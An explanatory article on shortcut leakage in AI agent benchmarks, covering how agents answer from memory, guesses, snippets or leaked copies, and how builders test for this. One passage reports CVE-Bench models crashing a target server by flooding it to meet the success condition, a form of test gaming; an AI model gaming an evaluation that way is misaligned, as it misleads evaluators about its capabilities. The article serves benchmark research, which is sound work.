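# Shortcut leakage in agent benchmarks: testing whether a question can be answered without its intended evidence

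## What counts as a shortcut

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many recent benchmarks test systems that search the web and interpret images. Their builders write each question so that answering it should require particular evidence, such as a detail in a photograph or facts collected from several pages. Shortcut leakage occurs when a system can reach the correct answer without that evidence. The system may recall the answer from training, guess it or find it in a line of search results, and it then gets the same score as a system that used the evidence.

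### How a searching agent works

An agent is a language model that acts in steps with tools such as web search, a page reader and image search. At each step, the model produces a request, such as a search query. Software carries out the request and adds the result to a record, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer. The trace is the record of the agent's queries, opened pages, tool results and intermediate text.

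*VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a set of 204 human-written visual search tasks, gave agents five tools: a text-based web search, a page reader, an image search that starts from words, a reverse image search that starts from a picture, and a cropping tool for enlarging part of an image. Each search returned at most five results, and the page reader cut pages off at 12,000 characters. An agent had to answer within 30 rounds and 60 tool calls.

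A web search returns a list of page titles and addresses, each with a snippet, a short piece of text readable without opening the page. According to *Control your snippets in search results*, Google's guidance for site owners, Google's software creates snippets automatically, mostly from the page's content, and picks the content that best relates to the user's search. The same page can therefore appear with different snippets for different queries, and a well-chosen query may produce a snippet containing the one relevant sentence from a long page.

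*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task, the metric and the claim made from the result. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key (the reference answer). Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. A shortcut damages construct validity because a correct answer, correctly scored, can then lead to a wrong claim about the skill, and the score alone cannot reveal the error. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review gave any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

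Psychologists found the same problem in animals long ago. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) retells the case of rats that seemed to run a maze by telling subtle colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

### Six ways to Vienna

In an invented example, a benchmark shows a photograph of a domed public library and asks, "This library opened in 1908 on the site of a burnt-down ropeworks. In which city did its architect study?" The expected answer is Vienna.

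The question's author expected the solver to compare the dome and doorway with pictures on the web and find that the building stands in a town called Tarnwick. A page on the town's history names the architect, Ida Corrow. Her entry in a biographical dictionary, which doesn't mention the library, gives the city where she studied. The photograph and those two pages are the intended evidence, which is the image, page or chain of pages that the question's author meant a solver to need. A shortcut is any way to reach the correct answer without some of the intended evidence. Six shortcuts are described below.

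A model may produce "Vienna" from memory, without a search, if Corrow's biography was in its training data. It may also have memorized only part of the route, such as where the architect studied, and still have to identify the building and find the architect. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for writing search questions that resist shortcuts, uses the term prior-knowledge binding for cases where the solver names the answer before any retrieved evidence supports it. This may not be visible in the trace, because an agent can still search to confirm an answer it already had.

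A model can guess without knowing anything about Corrow. Vienna is a plausible place for an architect of that period to have studied, and a model that picks the most likely city will sometimes be right. One way to tell guessing from memory is to ask the same question about ten other architects. A model that is guessing will answer Vienna for most of them, while one that remembers will give different cities. Models can also guess correctly on questions that aren't multiple-choice. In *BearCubs*, a benchmark of 111 questions for web-browsing agents, Song, Thai and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Deep Research on 55 questions that required video or interactive pages, which it had little ability to handle. It answered 10.9% correctly, and after reading its traces they attributed these correct answers to "sheer guessing".

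A search snippet can reveal the answer before the agent opens the page. Suppose the agent identifies the library and its architect as the question's author intended, then searches for Corrow's education. The results show the phrase "studied in Vienna" under the dictionary's title, and the agent stops there. It has skipped only reading the dictionary page. If pasting the whole question into a search box brings up the same phrase, however, the agent can skip nearly all the intended steps.

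A single page may state all the facts the agent needs. For example, a tourist site might describe the library as the work of "Ida Corrow, who had studied in Vienna". The agent still has to identify the building and, unlike in the snippet route, open and read a page, but it doesn't have to combine facts from separate pages. Deng and colleagues list this among their shortcut risks as evidence co-coverage, meaning that one piece of evidence settles several clues at once. They also formally describe the route to a question's answer that takes the least effort.

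An agent may be able to identify the building from text, without the photograph. The question mentions 1908 and a burnt-down ropeworks, and a search for those words could lead straight to Tarnwick. The agent would then read both intended pages and combine them as planned, skipping only the photograph. That would be a serious problem for a benchmark of visual search but no problem for one of multi-page reading.

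Last, the agent's search may turn up a posted copy of the question with its answer. This is one form of search-time contamination, in which an agent's search during a test returns the test's own question, source passage or answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts such leaks into three levels. As with the tourist page, one visit is enough. But the tourist page would exist without the benchmark, and anyone curious about the library could have found it, whereas the posted copy helps only with this test.

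These routes can combine. A search for the ropeworks might return the tourist page with "studied in Vienna" in its snippet, and the agent would have its answer after one query, without using the photograph or opening a page. Deleting the ropeworks from the question would prevent that search, but the agent could still answer from memory, by guessing or from the tourist page.

### Contamination and easy questions

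Training-data contamination means that a model was trained on text containing a benchmark's questions or answers. It depends on the model's training history, so a different model may be free of it. The shortcuts in the Tarnwick question are mostly in its wording and in the pages around it, where any capable agent can find them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes a similar distinction. It uses "solution contamination" for an agent's access, during the test, to information it should not have had, and notes that this can happen even when the benchmark is too new for the model to have trained on it.

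Ordinary knowledge and benchmark leakage are hardest to tell apart when a model answers from memory. It may recall Vienna because it trained on a biography of the architect Corrow or because it trained on a leaked copy of the benchmark. Both produce the same answer but need different remedies. Choosing a more obscure architect would help against ordinary knowledge but not against a leak.

An easy question differs from one with a shortcut because its intended route is short, and a solver who gets it right has still used the intended evidence. One BearCubs question asks what colour of circle appears on Patatap, an interactive website, when the background is pink and the user presses the C key. A person needs only to open the site and press a key. Anthropic's Computer Use agent failed because the page did not respond to its keystrokes as expected. An easy question can therefore still test the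 skill its author cares about, although a solver could also guess the answer to this one, since its wording includes "basic color".

A shortcut can also require some ingenuity. Song and colleagues removed a question about a video game trailer after Deep Research answered it without using the video. Deep Research relied on a forum comment, inferring that "Dude" in the comment meant the player in the trailer. Human difficulty ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a question has a shortcut.

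### When an unexpected route is a fault

Suppose an agent matches the photograph of the library to a drawing by Corrow in an online catalogue of work by former students of a Vienna school of architecture. The catalogue entry establishes where she studied. The agent has opened neither of the pages that the question's author had in mind, so it took a shortcut by the definition above. But it also researched the answer rather well, so it isn't clear that the builders should discard the question.

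Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". For a benchmark, it depends on what people claim the score shows. The question is sound if the builders claim to test whether agents can recognise a building from its appearance, because this agent did that. But if they claim to test whether agents can join facts across pages, a correct answer found through the catalogue is no evidence of that skill, however clever the search.

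Song and colleagues take roughly this view. They call such routes workarounds and advise benchmark builders to filter them out when testing a particular mode of interaction. In their own benchmark, they removed 13 questions from the half that called for video, images or interactive pages, mostly because Deep Research had found a text-based workaround. The other half tests text-based browsing, so answering from text is intended there. Wu and colleagues, whose whole benchmark tests visual search, are stricter. Under their principle of "visual indispensability", nothing else, including the question text, page titles, captions and the model's own knowledge, may substitute for the critical visual evidence. They discard any task with a shorter unintended path.

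The same action can be a shortcut for one question but not for another. One example is a whole-image search, which is a reverse image search that uses the entire picture given with the question. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, MMSearch, because such a search can extract what the picture shows and leave the agent with text-only work. The Tarnwick question's author expected solvers to match the photograph against the web, so a whole-image search is the first step in answering it.

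People who build agents for customers have reason to care less about how an agent reaches its result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. The post advises grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took", since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It also asks for tasks on which passing "genuinely requires solving the problem". The two recommendations are compatible as long as the problem is clearly specified. If the problem is to get a traveller the right flight, any permitted method will do. But a benchmark builder may want to test whether the agent can read a photograph, in which case answering without the photograph is a shortcut.

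CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit a known software vulnerability, which the agent proves by causing some effect on a target server, such as making it unresponsive. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, report that some models just flooded the server with data until it crashed, which met the success condition without showing that they could exploit the vulnerability. On CAISI's internal version of the test, at least 4.8% of the logs contained successful solutions that relied on this kind of cheating. In the same write-up, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, holds that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood it. Calling a solution a shortcut in this sense doesn't accuse the model of dishonesty. Shortcuts can still make scores unfair, because a model that keeps closer to the intended task can end up with a lower one.

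Builders can also overcorrect by barring legitimate strategies, which makes an evaluation understate what an agent could do in practice. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes an old instruction that forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability. CAISI relaxed it to let agents download the target's source code, since human researchers would often do the same.

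Even where only the answer matters, two of the six routes remain faults. A lucky guess on Vienna is no reason to trust the agent on the next architect, and the posted copy won't help with a question that no benchmark contains. Using the tourist page is not a fault, because a sensible person would use it too. Memory and snippets are often good enough, but they leave the user with less to check. Some users do care about the source, however. One BearCubs question was about how a particular encyclopedia transcribes a Lycian character. OpenAI's Operator agent found a copy of the book but left it, took an answer from another website and got it wrong.

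### Withholding the evidence

The usual way to check whether a question leaks is the partial-input test, which withholds part of the evidence from a solver to see whether it still answers correctly. If a question is meant to require a photograph, but an agent correctly answers "Vienna" without receiving it, then there is another way to reach the answer.

The method comes from older tests of reading and vision, where it took a slightly different form. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a procedure in which researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, and then train and test a new model on the reduced examples. High accuracy means that the dataset can to some extent be solved in an unintended way, without the removed input. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension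 Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on the passage without the question, or the question without the passage. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a reading benchmark, a model given no question scored above 50%, and sometimes matched a model given the full input.

Builders of agent benchmarks usually test for shortcuts by removing inputs or tools from an existing model or agent, rather than training a new one. In a closed-book test, the model has no search or other tools, so a correct answer suggests that it remembered or guessed. A blind test removes the image or video and keeps the question text. In a text-search test, the agent may search and read text but may not search for or inspect images on the web, which exposes routes like the one through the ropeworks. None of these tests catches the tourist page if the agent still has the photograph and a search engine. To catch it,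 a builder has to check what searches return and which pages agents open.

A correct answer under these conditions shows that a route exists, but not that an agent with all its tools and evidence would take it, a caution that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats from Feng and colleagues. The classic demonstration that a shortcut was actually used is the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how investigators found that he was reading the questioner's face, because he could not answer when he could not see it. They tested him by withholding the suspected cue, whereas a partial-input test withholds the intended evidence and checks whether performance holds up.

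## What a model can answer with no image and no search

When a question comes with a photograph and calls for web research, a tester can combine the blind test and the closed-book test by withholding both the image and the search tools. Any correct answer must then come from the wording of the question or from the model's training. These tests require only the questions, the answer key and a few models.

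### Running a blind test

*HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with human viewers on questions about pictures, tested every model on the same 960 questions twice, first with the images and then without them. In the second round, models that accept text alone received only the question and its answer options, and models that require an image received a plain grey one of the original size. The models answered 57–94% of the questions correctly with the images and 49–60% without them, so the best model without images outscored the weakest model with them.

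The runs with and without the image should otherwise be identical, including the instructions on whether to guess. A model that replies that it can't see a picture scores zero on that question, even if it could have named the answer. A blind test that lets models decline therefore understates how many questions can be answered without the image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, when they gave text-only models the questions from six image benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo got 10.1% right on SEED, where random choice would give 24.3%. It got 26.8% after they added two worked examples to the prompt, partly to discourage refusals. With the same change, Qwen1.5-72B went from 21.4% to 42.4% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions.

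Refusals also make models harder to compare. Chen and colleagues ran vision-language models without images and compared each with the text-only model it was built on. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU, 17.9 points more than its text-only base, Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers took such gaps as a sign that benchmark questions had leaked into the image-and-text training data. But Mixtral reached 35.1% when given the two worked examples, so about half of the gap may come from how readily a model answers in the expected form rather than from leaked questions.

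A single blind run shows how much of a benchmark one model can answer, but it is not enough to decide which questions to discard, because the model may have guessed some answers correctly. Builders therefore test several models, often sampling each one several times, and discard a question only when the number of correct models or the share of correct responses reaches a set threshold.

### From balanced pairs to filters

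Tests without the image are about as old as models that answer questions about pictures. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) trained a version of its model that ignored the picture, and it scored 17.15%, against 19.43% for the best version that used it. People guessing without the pictures scored 7.86%. In the same year Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, told their question writers to ask only things that required the image. But the writers could see the image as they wrote, and they rarely asked about things that weren't in it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. Where they could, they paired each question with a second, similar image that changed the answer, so that a model without the images had to get one of the two wrong. A question-only model trained on the original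 data scored 48.21% on the original questions and 41.40% on the balanced ones. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) instead rearranged the data so that the usual answers in training were no longer the usual answers in the test. Neither method does much to stop a model from answering with general knowledge it learned elsewhere, and by 2024 benchmark builders were deleting questions that models could answer without the image. Chen and colleagues dropped every question that more than two of eight text-only models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest by hand to select the 1,500 questions of MMStar. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, ran four text-only models ten times each on MMMU and required an answer even when a model replied that it needed the image. They removed a question if at least three of the four models answered it correctly more than five times.

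### How many blind answers condemn a question

In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, DatologyAI (2026) applied a blind test to 33 existing datasets to produce a cleaner collection called DatBench. It gave the questions, without images, to 27 models of roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters. For most free-answer questions, one correct model was enough to discard the question, because a model is very unlikely to guess the exact answer. For most multiple-choice and counting questions, the threshold was four to eight correct models. Some free-answer datasets also had a higher threshold because their scoring gives credit for partial matches.

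The filter removed 254,146 of 471,120 questions, or 53.95%. The share removed ranged from 16.43% of questions about tables and diagrams to 72.07% of those in the General category. DatologyAI sorts the questions that models can answer without the image into three kinds. Some need only world knowledge, such as how many developmental stages a mosquito has. Others are about things that nearly always look the same, such as what colour a toilet is. The rest are puzzles that contain all the information needed to solve them, such as how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30.

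The 72.07% figure is the share of questions that the filter discarded, and any one model could answer far fewer of them blind. About 97% of the General category comes from VQA-v2, Goyal and colleagues' balanced dataset. DatologyAI gave it a threshold of one correct model, although many of its questions have yes-or-no answers, which some of 27 models will get right by chance. For four-option questions, the threshold was close to the six or seven correct models out of 27 that guessing alone would produce. The filter therefore probably discarded some sound questions.

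Filtering VQA-v2 in this way also breaks up its pairs, which prevent a model from gaining by always guessing the obvious answer or always avoiding it. Suppose one picture shows a white toilet and its partner shows a pink one. Models without the images answer "white", so the filter discards the question about the white toilet and keeps the one about the pink toilet. The remaining questions will tend to have surprising answers, and a model could gain a little by avoiding the obvious ones.

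Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models from different companies only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. They drew eight responses per question from each model, pooled the 40 responses, and removed the question if more than half were correct, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. Text-only accuracy was highest on AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, at 66.7%. On MMMU it was 51.2%.

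They trace these scores to two causes, wording that gives the answer away and world knowledge. Chen and colleagues had found examples of both. One question asked, "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Another showed a map but asked for the capital of Nebraska, which can be answered without it. They suggest asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead, so that the solver has to read the map. A builder can fix some questions by rewording them, but rewording won't help when the fact is common knowledge, as with the mosquito.

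Filtering by the models' average accuracy keeps different questions than filtering by how many models answer correctly. If one of the five models always knows the answer and the other four never do, the average is 20% and the question stays in MMGist, but DatBench's threshold of one correct model would discard it. The stricter rule catches knowledge that few models have, but it also discards a larger number of sound questions. DatologyAI could accept that loss because it started with so many.

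Whatever rule a benchmark builder uses to decide whether a question can be answered without its image, the result depends on the models tested. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, got 59.7% on AI2D without the diagrams. Two years later, the five models in *MMGist*, most of them their makers' smaller and cheaper versions, averaged 66.7%. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but models may well now be able to answer questions without the image that they couldn't in 2024.

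A benchmark can also keep all its questions and adjust the scoring. *HumanVQA* repeated its analysis for each model using only the questions that the model had missed without the image, which left between 317 and 498 of the 960. But each model is then scored on a different set of questions, so their scores are hard to rank.

### Whether the image would have been enough

A correct answer given without the image shows that the text is enough, but not whether the image alone would also have been enough. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, tested models with the image and the question, the question alone, the image alone, and neither. The answer options were present in all four conditions, so the last one shows how often models can answer from the options alone.

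Write p(both), p(text), p(image) and p(options) for the chance of a correct answer in each condition. The score for a question that needs image and text together is

p(both) − max(p(image), p(text)).

The score for a question that the text settles is

p(text) − max(p(image), p(options)).

One example question asks for the colour of a sidewalk and offers blue, green, gray and brown as options. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models answer correctly 95% of the time with everything, 90% with the text, 30% with the image and 25% with the options alone. The question scores 0.05 for needing both text and image, and 0.60 for being answerable from the text. Models do badly with the image alone because they don't know which object the question is about.

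Raw accuracies can mislead. If models read charts badly, adding a chart won't raise their scores, and a question that depends on the chart will seem not to. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model that separates each AI model's ability from each question's difficulty. They combine it with a second estimate of how much the image and the text each reveal, computed from the image, text and correct answer.

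Human labels for 3,000 questions, 1,000 each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench, provided a check on the results. Five people tried each question with only the image and the options, and five with only the text and the options. If most people in a group were right, that input counted as sufficient. A question about the capital of Wyoming, with Wyoming highlighted on a map, counted as answerable from either the image or the text. The method agreed with the human labels on 61.3% of questions, compared with 41.5% for raw accuracy differences and 25.0% for random labels.

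That is a clear improvement, but it still disagrees with people on nearly two questions in five, so a builder should use it to pick questions for review rather than to delete them automatically. The human labels are also imperfect because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, they depend on what the annotators know. One MMMU question asks which pathway produces oxaloacetate, and a person who has never studied biochemistry would need help that a language model doesn't. What the models know matters more for finding shortcuts. The method has also been tried only on multiple-choice questions.

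### Facts too new to remember

Questions for web-searching agents usually ask for a name, a date or a title without listing options, which makes guessing harder, but models can still answer many of them from memory. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six models without search on four existing benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing. Each model had four tries per question, and one right answer was enough for the question to count as answered. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across the models and benchmarks, with an average of 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp.

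Counting the best of four tries raises scores, so the 44.5% is not comparable with an ordinary BrowseComp score, which is an average. Counted the same way, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% with search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8% with search but only 20.4% without it. The two models look similar on a leaderboard, but MiniMax could have answered far more of the questions from memory. Some of that difference may be due to DeepSeek's reasoning mode being switched off in its closed-book runs.

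Fan and colleagues then built LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark that memory shouldn't help with. People wrote its 335 questions, starting from recent records of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The builders left out world-famous events because models can pick them up quickly through later training. Each question needed at least one clue based on a fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and they discarded a question if all its recent pages could be replaced.

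Every model scored below 2% closed-book. With search, the eleven models' average scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but in its results the drop ranges from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0.

Scores could also have fallen because the new questions were harder. To rule that out, Fan and colleagues recruited a separate group of people to answer questions from both benchmarks using only web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took about as long on both sets. The new questions are evidently no harder for people, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' scores fell because the models could no longer rely on memory.

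Memory probably explains much of the drop, but individual models' drops don't closely match their closed-book scores. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score and fell by 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1 scored about half as high, 23.3%, and fell by 34.1. Something else must also contribute, possibly copies of BrowseComp's questions that agents come across while searching, since the benchmark has been public since 2025.

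The order of the models also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the eleven on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only eleven models, a few swaps in rank could produce that difference.

A question with a recent clue can sometimes be answered without recent knowledge. One published example asks for a software product affected by a new vulnerability, and the answer is WorkTime. The other clues are that the product's name relates to labour, that the World Health Organization once published a report on the same subject, and that the maker is a Canadian company with a nest-building bird in its name. A model that knew the company could name the product without knowing about the vulnerability. Judging by the closed-book scores, this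 rarely happened with the models of spring 2026. Models trained since then may also have learned the recent facts, so the closed-book test needs repeating for each new model.

### When search cannot confirm the answer

A closed-book score doesn't show whether a model relies on memory when it can search. An agent with search may still start from a remembered answer and search only to confirm it, which is the prior-knowledge binding that Deng and colleagues describe.

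Fan and colleagues tried to detect this with BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark in which agents search a fixed library of documents instead of the live web. The library's creators had labelled the documents that support each answer. The researchers removed all of these from the search index, so that models could not use them to confirm an answer, but left the search tool working. Every model then scored lower than it had with no search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, Kimi-K2.6 from 25.5% to 2.3%, and the average over six models from 26.1% to 6.2%.

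Fan and colleagues interpret this as agents guessing from memory, searching mainly to check the guess, and losing direction when the check fails. The traces from searches of the full library give this some support. More than half of the queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. Agents also often ignored supporting documents that their searches returned. Fan and colleagues counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, and the rate was between 24.7% and 32.2% for the four models they report. Agents finished many BrowseComp questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer, but they rarely did so on LiveBrowseComp.

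The queries are weaker evidence than they seem, because a query that starts from the model's own reasoning doesn't necessarily contain a remembered answer. The model may be checking a hunch, as a person doing ordinary research would.

The fall in scores has at least two other possible causes. One is that the search results misled the agents. The index still held what the researchers call hard negatives, documents that look relevant but don't help. If the dictionary entry on Corrow is gone but an entry on another library architect, who studied in Prague, remains, an agent might well submit Prague. An agent that trusted documents over its memory would be the most likely to make this mistake. If so, the fall could be a sign that agents relied too little on memory. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that search can pull agents away from correct answers and towards these documents.

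The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to note uncertainty and "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent that followed the search prompt and found no support for Vienna could reasonably decline to answer and be marked wrong. This effect could be large, since GPT-4 Turbo's score on SEED more than doubled after a prompt change meant partly to reduce refusals. But it can't fully explain the drop in scores, because the Kimi models used a different search prompt and their scores also fell steeply.

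The experiment shows that after an unsuccessful search, models often fail to give correct answers they have memorized. It can't show how many of an agent's correct answers in a normal run came from memory. It also had only one blocked condition, which mixed irrelevant documents with misleading ones. Repeating it with only irrelevant documents, and with the same instructions about guessing in both conditions, would help separate the explanations. If scores stayed as low, neither the misleading documents nor the guessing instructions could be the main cause.

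## Checking a question against search results

Even if no model can answer a question from memory, a single search may reveal the answer. Many benchmark builders therefore search for the answer before they accept a question. This takes little effort, but which questions it catches depends on what they type, how far down the results they read and whether they open any pages.

### From query to verdict

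A builder checking the Tarnwick question might first paste all of it into a search engine. A query that long could easily return general pages about library architecture that don't mention Vienna. The builder would then search for fragments of the question. One fragment, "library 1908 burnt-down ropeworks", might bring up the tourist site, with "who had studied in Vienna" in its snippet. A builder who searched only for the whole question would have missed that snippet and accepted the question.

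*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp with 289 questions, describes this step more exactly than most papers. Its question writers tried three keyword combinations on each of three search engines, Baidu, Bing and Google. If the correct answer appeared on the first page of results from any engine, they revised the question or added constraints. Using several engines helps because each ranks pages differently. But the writers chose their own keywords, and a writer who has the intended route in mind may not think of the phrase a stranger would try first.

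Other builders read further down the results. *LiveBrowseComp* required that the answer not appear in the first three pages of results for the question or a trivial rewording of it. For *InteractComp*, whose questions are deliberately ambiguous so that the agent has to ask the user for details, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the first five pages of Google results by hand. Reading further gives some protection against changes in ranking, since a page in fortieth place today may be in fourth place next month. But agents often see only the top of the list. The search tools in VisSearch-Bench returned at most five results, so an agent could reach a page in fortieth place only by writing a better query. For a builder with limited time, trying more queries is probably more useful than reading more pages of results.

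The most demanding search includes the answer in the query. *MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 162 questions that each need an image, a video or some other non-text source. Reviewers split every question into sub-questions and tried to answer each one through a text-only Google search. They then searched again with the correct answer added to the query, making up to 20 searches. For the Tarnwick question, they would type something like "Ida Corrow studied Vienna".

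An agent that doesn't know the answer could still write that query by guessing Vienna and searching to confirm it. The second pass therefore finds pages that such an agent could reach, which a builder searching only from the question would miss. Wang and colleagues pass a question if at least one of its sub-questions has no text-only answer in either pass, because the benchmark needs only one step that depends on something other than text.

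Somebody then has to decide whether the results contain the answer. A string search for "Vienna" may match a snippet about a different architect, or miss a page that implies the answer in other words, such as one that places Corrow at "the academy on Schillerplatz". String searches are even less reliable for short numerical answers, because a "3" or a "12" appears on almost any page. A language model can judge the results in bulk, but a benchmark builder with a few hundred questions can reasonably have people read them.

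When a search turns up the answer, the builder can remove the question or rewrite it. Rewriting keeps much of the work that went into the question. In MERRIN's first round of review, reviewers rejected about 39.5% of the candidate questions for various reasons, including text shortcuts. Of the rejected questions, 45.3% passed the second round after revision.

But rewriting a question can create new shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues' writers made questions harder by adding implicit constraints or disguising telling words. An added constraint is also an added search term. A writer might include the burnt-down ropeworks, for example, to make the Tarnwick question harder. Disguising a detail can instead make the question ambiguous. If the question mentioned only "a former industrial site", the search for the ropeworks would fail, but a second library might then fit the description. Zhou and colleagues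 later removed 115 of 404 questions because more than one answer was possible, although they don't attribute this to the rewriting. A rewritten question therefore needs to go through all the checks again.

### The snippet baseline in BearCubs

Song and colleagues require that the answer to a BearCubs question not appear in Google's snippets or top-ranked results when someone searches for the question or fragments of it. The researchers wrote 65 of the 111 questions. Trained freelancers wrote the rest, and the researchers accepted 58.23% of their submissions. At least two of the researchers checked each question, along with the pages and steps that lead to its answer, against the benchmark's criteria. The rule as worded in the paper sets no number of queries and no cut-off for "top-ranked", so the result depends a good deal on how persistently the checker searches.

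Song and colleagues also ran an automated check on the finished benchmark. Software sent each question to Google as a single query, collected the titles and snippets of up to ten results, and gave them to a language model along with the question. The model could not open a page or search again. The researchers tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 this way and also asked both models the questions without any search results.

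| Model | Correct without search | Correct with snippets | Wrong with snippets | "No answer found" with snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 (2.7%) | 0 (0.0%) | 4 | 107 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 (8.1%) | 2 (1.8%) | 16 | 93 |

Both models did worse with search results than without them, which the prompt can explain. It told the models to answer from the search results, adding "Do not use your own knowledge", and to reply "No answer found" if the results gave no clear answer. GPT-4o gave that reply to 107 of the 111 questions. Without search, the models could guess, and Song and colleagues judged that DeepSeek R1's correct answers in that condition were mostly guesses. The prompt with search results ruled out both guessing and answering from memory, so the fall from 8.1% to 1.8% is not evidence that search results confused the model.

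Search can lower scores for other reasons too. On BrowseComp-ZH, Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 answered 23.2% of the questions correctly without web access but only 7.6% with web search. They suspect the model has trouble reconciling the information it retrieves with what it learned in training. Something similar may have happened on BearCubs, but the prompt would have hidden it.

The baseline shows how little a single query's snippets contain. DeepSeek R1 answered two of the 111 questions correctly (1.8%), but Song and colleagues classed one of those answers as resting on no source, so the model answered only one question from the search results. Three repeat runs also scored low, at 0.9%, 2.7% and 2.7%.

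Song and colleagues conclude that models cannot easily retrieve the answers from search snippets, but their baseline supports this only for queries that use the whole question. They did not test fragments of the question, although the rule for question writers covers them, and an agent would normally start with a short query and change it after seeing the results. Perplexity's sonar-pro, a commercial model with its own search, answered six questions correctly, and the researchers traced four of those answers to a reliable source or the source named in the question. Those four may have been found legitimately, since half of BearCubs tests text-based browsing, but they suggest that light searching can do better than the baseline did.

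The builder could easily make the baseline more informative by adding a condition in which the model sees the same snippets but may also use its own knowledge and guess. The difference between that score and the score without search would better estimate how much the snippets help. The builder could also have a model write five short queries for each question and pool the snippets, which would be closer to what agents do and still wouldn't require opening any pages.

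### Letting an agent look for the shortcut

The question writers had meant all the questions that called for video, images or interactive pages to withstand a Google search, but a text-based agent can find material that people searching by hand would miss. As a stronger check, Song and colleagues ran agents that work mainly from text. They removed 13 questions as a result, leaving 55 in this half of the benchmark.

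The removed question about the game trailer shows how a search check can miss such a route. The question was how many times the boss damaged the player, and the answer was zero. Deep Research relied on a forum comment, "Dude's health bar didn't drop the whole time", which contains neither the number nor the word "damage". Software searching the results for the answer's text would not have flagged the comment, and a person skimming the snippets could easily have missed it too.

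Song and colleagues attribute Deep Research's 10.9% accuracy on the remaining 55 questions to guessing, but their breakdown of sources supports this for only five of the six correct answers, which it lists as having no source. It lists the other as coming from a reliable source or the one the question specified. That question may therefore still have been answerable from text, and it would have been worth rechecking.

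The 10.9% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had already removed the questions that OpenAI's Deep Research could solve from text. Any agent used as a filter will look weak on the questions that remain. Results from other agents are better evidence. Google's Deep Research got two of the 55 right and Grok 3 DeepSearch got one, and neither can operate a web page through a virtual keyboard and mouse. But both also did worse than OpenAI's agent on the text-based half, scoring 42.9% and 21.4% against its 60.7%, so they might have missed a shortcut that a better searcher would find. A benchmark builder with the budget should filter with one strong agent and test the remaining questions with another of similar strength.

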